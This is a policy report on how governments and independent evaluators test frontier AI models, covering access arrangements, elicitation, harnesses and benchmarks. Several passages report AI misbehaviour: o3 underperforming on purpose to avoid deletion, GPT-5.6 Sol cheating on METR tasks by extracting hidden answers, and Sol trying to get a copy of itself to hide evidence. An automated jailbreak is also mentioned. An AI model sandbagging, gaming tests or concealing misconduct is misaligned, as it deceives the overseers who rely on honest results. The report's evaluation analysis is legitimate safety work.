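In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that the order gives the NSA's director too much authority. On her reading, the director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The text of the order is less clear. It assigns the director the "determination", which most naturally means the choice of threshold, and it doesn't specify who will apply the threshold to each model. It also requires the director to consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration, so Liu's objection stands even if several of them share the decision.

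Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These nonprofit institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services after an outside assessment. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

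The proposal would probably catch technical errors, because a second group of specialists would examine the benchmark. It would do less to counter political pressure. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres, so an assessor would sometimes have to criticise an important customer. Another review would also take up some of the 30 days if it happened after a model arrived, so it seems sensible to review the benchmark beforehand.

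### Pressure on companies that say no

Ten days after the order was issued, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, barring all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* said this amounted to a blanket ban, because a company can hardly check the nationality of everyone who uses a widely distributed product.

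On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Adam Conner concludes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because companies have seen what can happen to one that displeases the government.

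Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration on most issues, and he has stronger evidence for part of his claim than for the rest. The GPT-5.6 episode shows that a major developer changed a launch because the government asked it to, but not that OpenAI was afraid of export controls. The reason for the controls on Anthropic is disputed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people say Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If so, the government may have been punishing the export rather than warning other developers. Whatever the reason, the next company to receive a request would have known about the ban.

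Export controls let a government stop a developer from sharing a model, but they do not compel the developer to give the model to testers. In practice, the threat of a blocked launch could secure much the same access, because a company that expects to need the government's goodwill at launch will find it hard to refuse a request for an early copy. The American system may therefore produce more access than one would expect from a system called voluntary. But that access depends on what officials want at the time, and no published rule limits what they can ask for in return.

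### CAISSI stops publishing

Even when testers get access to a model, the public may learn little about it. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI's reports on models had suddenly stopped, according to the Associated Press. On 28 October, however, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark is a method for testing models, so it does not replace CAISSI's reports, which gave results for particular models.

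Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was neglecting risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights by treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, asked what role was left for government testing if the largest companies were also being urged to hire outside evaluators.

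Defenders of the change argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a testing body is not much use if nobody in power listens to it. The Associated Press gave no example of anyone altering a CAISI finding, but outsiders would have no way to notice if someone did while the centre publishes nothing. AISI is part of a government too, but it publishes many of its results, so outside experts can check them for signs of political interference.

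### Europe's legal power

The EU AI Act gives the AI Office a right to demand access to general-purpose models, which the American system lacks. Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained from the developer are not enough to show whether the developer complies with the act. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts.

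For either purpose, the European Commission can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its legal basis, its reasons, the deadline and the possible fine. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to test models on its behalf, so its own staff do not need all the necessary skills. The experts must be independent of AI developers, which rules out many of the people who know the most about frontier models.

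Article 92 mentions source code, but a tester with the code and without the weights would learn little about what a language model can do. The code describes how to train and run the model, while nearly everything the model has learned is in its weights. The words "further appropriate technical means" could cover fine-tuning, access to activations or a version without refusals, but Article 92 names none of these, and a developer could dispute a demand for them.

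The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No evaluation under Article 92 seems to have become public by December 2026, so nobody yet knows how quickly a developer would comply or how deep the access would be. The power also works better for models already on sale than for unreleased ones, because the act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market. It does not guarantee the AI Office several weeks with a model before launch.

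### Bills in Congress

Two American bills would replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties, in very different ways. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

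Under the bill, the government would license private "independent verification organizations", and the biggest companies would have to submit to their review. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for a "very large" developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so only a few companies would qualify. A system like this needs fewer government testers, but the government would have to know enough about testing to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

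The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

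The bill lets the developer release the model anyway if the government misses its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also means the law would guarantee a full test before release only if the NSA had enough staff to finish on time.

| Route | Can the developer refuse? | When the access comes | Who does the testing | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Before and after release | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
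| Executive Order 14409 | Formally, yes | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | National security agencies | Framework unpublished; OpenAI submitted Astra |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only by risking a fine | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | AI Office or experts it appoints | Enforceable since August 2026; no known use |
| FRONTIER Act | No, for very large developers | Not tied to a fixed period before release | Licensed private organisations | Sponsor rewriting the bill |
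| American AI Security Act | No | 30 to 60 days before release | NSA | In committee |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One obstacle was a plan to override state laws on how companies build AI models. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Trahan is now reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

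### How the UK lost access and got some of it back

AISI had money, skilled staff and voluntary agreements with the major developers that gave it models before release. It had done about as well as a testing body can by asking for access, but in September 2026 this proved insufficient.

Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1, the latest version of its most powerful model, with AISI. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Bloomberg reported no explanation from Anthropic. The export controls that the US imposed on earlier Mythos models in June are a possible reason, but no official has confirmed a connection.

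On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not previously stopped AISI from testing unreleased American models, perhaps because the US reviews finished in time. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (republished in Business Standard), while the British government insisted that AISI was still working closely with both companies.

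On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately replied to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

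Narayan's statement supports the Telegraph's report, but he did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1, and the one model he named came from Google, which was not a target of the reported request. OpenAI did continue to cooperate, since AISI's Zero Energy results in December covered two of the company's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It is also unclear whether the new position will last. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks whether the unpublished US framework forbids companies to share models with foreign governments, which nobody outside the talks can answer. Narayan told reporters that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

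The interruption lasted less than three weeks, as far as the public record shows, and AISI could still test models already on sale, which anyone can do. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their developers. AISI stood to lose access to unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards, which only a developer can provide. A delay of a few weeks can take up all the time available for testing before a release.

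AISI lost access because of a decision in Washington that its own strengths could not prevent. Its testers' expertise may have helped to restore access, since both the companies and the US government benefit from AISI's results, but Narayan credited conversations between the UK and US governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already described how AI companies' case-by-case decisions about access were becoming matters of US national security. The US government can put pressure on the developers because they are based there, and the EU can threaten to fine them. The UK has no major developer of its own and no law that entitles AISI to a model.

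Parliament could pass a law like Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which would give AISI a legal basis for demanding access to models sold in Britain and make it harder for a company to withdraw quietly from an agreement. If a British demand conflicted with an American export control, companies would probably obey the government that could shut down their main business. Such a law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which was not available to any organisation in Britain.

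## Getting a model to show its full ability

A model's score depends on the harness, instructions and tools testers give it, and on how many attempts and tokens they allow. The harness also controls how much the model can see of its earlier work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how the testers ran the model is really a claim about a testing configuration.

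### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best score anyone could get from a model on a test and the score the testers got. Testers cannot be sure of the best possible score, because they would have to try every possible harness, prompt and budget, including those nobody has thought of yet. If someone gets a higher score without the model cheating, testers learn that the gap was larger than they thought, but no number of failed attempts can show that the gap is zero. A model may also fail on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, by O'Brien, describes OpenAI's o3 doing this on a chemistry test after it read that high-scoring models would be deleted.

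A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, then calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that even a company's own evaluation gives only a lower bound, because other people may later draw more capability from the model. A government that gets a developer's help with elicitation may get a higher *S*, but the developer doesn't know *B* either.

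One response is to add a safety margin to the measured score. The margin has to allow for later improvements by the developer, or by criminals who steal the weights. METR (2024) tried to estimate how much modest extra effort would raise scores, using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are now far too old to set a margin for current ones, but there are newer measurements of how much scores rise with more attempts, larger budgets and better harnesses.

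### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it attempt a task more than once. Suppose it solves a task in 5% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and might then report that the model cannot do the task, even though an attacker who makes fifty attempts will probably succeed. A success takes 20 attempts on average, so at $10 an attempt it costs about $200.

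This calculation applies to a single task with a fixed chance of success, and it can mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. A model that always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95 also averages 5%, but fifty attempts at each task would not raise its score. Real models are somewhere between these two cases, and repeated attempts help only with the tasks they sometimes solve. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

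To benefit from repeated attempts, the user must also be able to recognise the successful one. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but someone with fifty different recipes for a toxin may not know which one is right. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger worry in cyber tests than in most others. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, measured how much it helps to know which attempt is best. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus lowered its mean score by 0.2 points, and a majority vote raised it by 0.5. Picking the best of the three with the answer key raised it by 4.5 points.

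### What a larger budget adds

Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, to keep tests affordable and comparable. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and the security firm Irregular raised these limits on their private cyber tests. Models solved another 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last.

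Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% on UK AISI's simulated networks, which include The Last Ones, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* adds that raising the budget takes no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

A government that tested new models only with a small token budget would underestimate both their ability and how fast models are improving. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it can complete 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* put this horizon for the best models on cyber tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend for models released over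 the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-running series, although it accepts that the limit understates what models can do. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. The low scores are useful for comparing successive models, as long as readers don't treat them as the most a model can do.

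The gains are much less consistent outside cyber tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones. The models could submit an answer up to 999 times, and the harness summarised earlier work when it became too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the largest tested.

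| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
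| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. When UK AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on those benchmarks rose by about 25%. HealthBench scores hardly changed, even though the starting budget was tiny. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where it gets weak feedback or none.

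Some of the larger gains would be hard to reproduce in real use. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is more realistic in cyber tests, because an attacker finds out whether an attack has worked. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath result also comes from just 12 problems.

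In one of its own software tests, METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's estimated time horizon barely changed. *InfoOrgBench* likewise found no significant change when GPT-5.6 Terra used a higher reasoning effort, although that setting increased its token use by only 12%.

If a model's score has stopped rising by the time testers end a run, that is only weak evidence that the elicitation gap is small, because a time limit or a poor harness can also flatten the curve. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it was stuck, and Mythos Preview because it had completed most of the steps. A larger budget would probably do little for either, but a better harness might still help Sonnet.

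A public body can improve its tests without a developer's help by buying larger token budgets. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550. Long simulated attacks such as Zero Energy cost more per run.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can matter more than the budget. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with humans.

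In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's own context management. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
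| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. With the setting held fixed, the choice of harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than with the standard harness at the highest.

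The difference comes from what the model can remember. Astra reasons privately before each move. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes for itself. The adapter also preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders read the model's attempts and saw it working out each game afresh at every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026). The harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the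 output tokens.

It is debatable whether Astra's extra 37 points are hidden ability or outside help. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness minimal so that every company's model faces the same conditions, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly objects that the 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. The argument for hidden ability is that the adapter contains no information about the games and no tool for solving them. It gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, and the human players in ARC Prize's comparison could also remember their thoughts from the previous move.

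The stronger argument is that the model already had the ability and the standard harness hid part of it. A harness would be helping the model if it supplied part of the solution. A third set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG, comes closer to that. ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in it, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems right even though Astra wrote the tools itself.

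The distinction matters less when testing for dangerous abilities than when ranking models. According to TNW, any developer can use the features behind the adapter. Attackers could therefore use them too, and a safety tester who reported only the 62.7% would understate the risk. The standard score is still the right one for comparing models. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The comparison therefore made one generation's progress look bigger than it was.

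Outsiders can sometimes build such a harness without the developer's help. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness, though this is a company's claim about its own product. If either harness was tuned to these games, part of the gain reflects its engineers' work rather than the model's ability. Still, both results suggest that outsiders can close a large elicitation gap.

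A developer's harness doesn't always help, either. In February 2026 METR compared its own general harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned to their own models. It resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The company tools are mostly for working with a human, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered to do more when there was no user to reply. METR's harnesses presumably did not have a flaw as serious as the lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3, so the companies' tools had less to fix.

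### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not get a reliable result even with a good deal of help from OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

To measure a model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The horizon is the expert time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

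Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested with its simple loop harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it packed code into its early submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, depending on how it treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
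|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of handling runs in which the model cheated has a problem. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can hide ability, much as a refusal does. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

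METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and it treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. With so few hard tasks, a handful of disputed runs can move the result by days. A similar problem had arisen earlier with GPT-5.4, when removing the successes that came from cheating cut the estimate from about 13 hours to 6.

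METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own scores, which an independent test is supposed to check.

The cheating is also evidence about how the model behaves. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because subtler and more dangerous tendencies might then be noticed too. It would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says a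 traditional test before release cannot settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. They informally agreed that the review was only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or the report's tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same condition for its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

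OpenAI helped METR with refusals, hidden reasoning and setting up the harness. The measurement failed mainly because the tasks had loopholes and too few were hard enough. METR can work on both problems without OpenAI, since they are in its own test.

### What a developer can tell outside testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sets out how the company thinks outsiders should test its models. To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user might reasonably have. To compare models, they should fix the set-up in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should call it a lower bound.

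The guide gives an example from OpenAI's own cyber tests, in which GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when the harness used compaction. OpenAI says it gives evaluators specific advice on getting the most from a model and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. It also shares reasoning traces with testers who need them to look for deception.

When the result is a public ranking, OpenAI benefits from advising testers to try harder to draw out a model's abilities, because a better harness can raise its score. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same advice works against the company's commercial interest, because a higher score can delay or restrict a launch. Testers should still try both the developer's recommended set-up and their own and report the higher score, because a tester who used only the developer's set-up would have no way to notice if the advice left something out.

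The guide and OpenAI's other accounts of its work with evaluators point to several things that a developer knows, or can easily find out, and outsiders cannot:

| What the developer knows | Why testers need it | Can the developer write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| How the model handled memory and long conversations in training | The wrong settings can make it forget its own work | Yes, as settings |
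| Which tools and interfaces the model is used to | Unfamiliar ones can cause needless failures | Yes, as a harness with a guide |
| How scores rose with budget in internal tests | Testers can avoid stopping too early | Yes, as a curve |
| Whether test questions were in the training data | The model may be remembering answers | Yes, but outsiders have to trust the answer |
| How the model cheats or misbehaves in internal use | Testers know what to look for | Partly, as incident reports |
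| How to fine-tune the model for the worst case | Fine-tuning can reveal suppressed abilities | Only in part |

A developer's answers to a few direct questions can help evaluators a lot. METR (2025) said that OpenAI's replies to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Outside evaluators can also use guidance published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, which gives more specific advice on elicitation than earlier standards did.

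### What takes practice

Instructions cannot cover problems nobody has noticed yet. ARC Prize had been publishing results from its standard harness for months before OpenAI's engineers read the transcripts and worked out why the model was struggling. The settings that fixed the problem were in OpenAI's public documentation, but the engineers knew how the model normally behaved and could tell that something was wrong.

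Testers outside the companies can develop this kind of judgement. When METR compared the harnesses, it looked for tasks where the company tools did unusually badly and read the transcripts. Some of the failures were correct answers that its scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. AISI's experts have built their own harness for attacking safeguards. OpenAI reports that they found a universal jailbreak in a test of GPT-5.5, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write software that applied it automatically across a long series of harmful requests. Codex thus did some of the work that would once have needed more engineers.

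Fine-tuning for the worst case is harder to learn outside the major AI companies. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon elsewhere. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the training process. But they were judging experiments that OpenAI had designed and run, so they could not rule out that a different team would have drawn more ability from the model.

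Even an experienced team needs time with each new model. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then starts the roughly 1,000 runs that count. These could finish in a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With that little time, testers have to cut back on either the practice runs or the checking, and both can produce a wrong score.

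## What governments have built and tested on their own

Governments have produced test software, tasks and statistical methods that can be reused from one model to the next, unlike much of what testers learn from a developer.

### Inspect and The Last Ones

AISI wrote Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and released it as open source in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver (the procedure the model follows, including its tools) and a scorer that grades the result. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run an old test on a new model by changing one setting, or try a different solver without changing the tasks. The American centre, CAISI, also uses Inspect. It ran its agent tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and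 reasons again (CAISI, 2026).

AISI also built The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to McFadyen and colleagues. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that an average step count is a rough measure because some steps take far more work than others.

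Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). With samples this small, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, and in AISI's April evaluation the earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

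AISI concluded that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. It could detect this only because Anthropic had supplied both checkpoints under a voluntary agreement. AISI had published a paper on its simulated networks, so another institute could build something similar, but that institute could not have measured the change without the unreleased model.

Government testers can also run out of hard tasks. AISI has a suite of 95 narrower cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. In February it calculated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared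 with every eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Leaving out any one model kept the newer figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small token budget. The suite can therefore show that the newest models are better than the old trend predicted, but not how much better.

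### Chinese models with public weights

A government can test a model whose weights are public without the developer's permission. CAISI has done this mainly with Chinese models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan tells it to evaluate.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

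Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. CAISI ran it on cloud hardware itself, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, to check that it had set the model up properly. It also committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions developers had not seen. One of these was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

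| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
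| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, its model performed about as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

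The pattern in the table is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained its model with the well-known public tests in mind. One would expect this pattern if it had, but the held-out tests also measure different abilities from the public ones, and DeepSeek did just as badly on the cyber benchmark, which was not held out.

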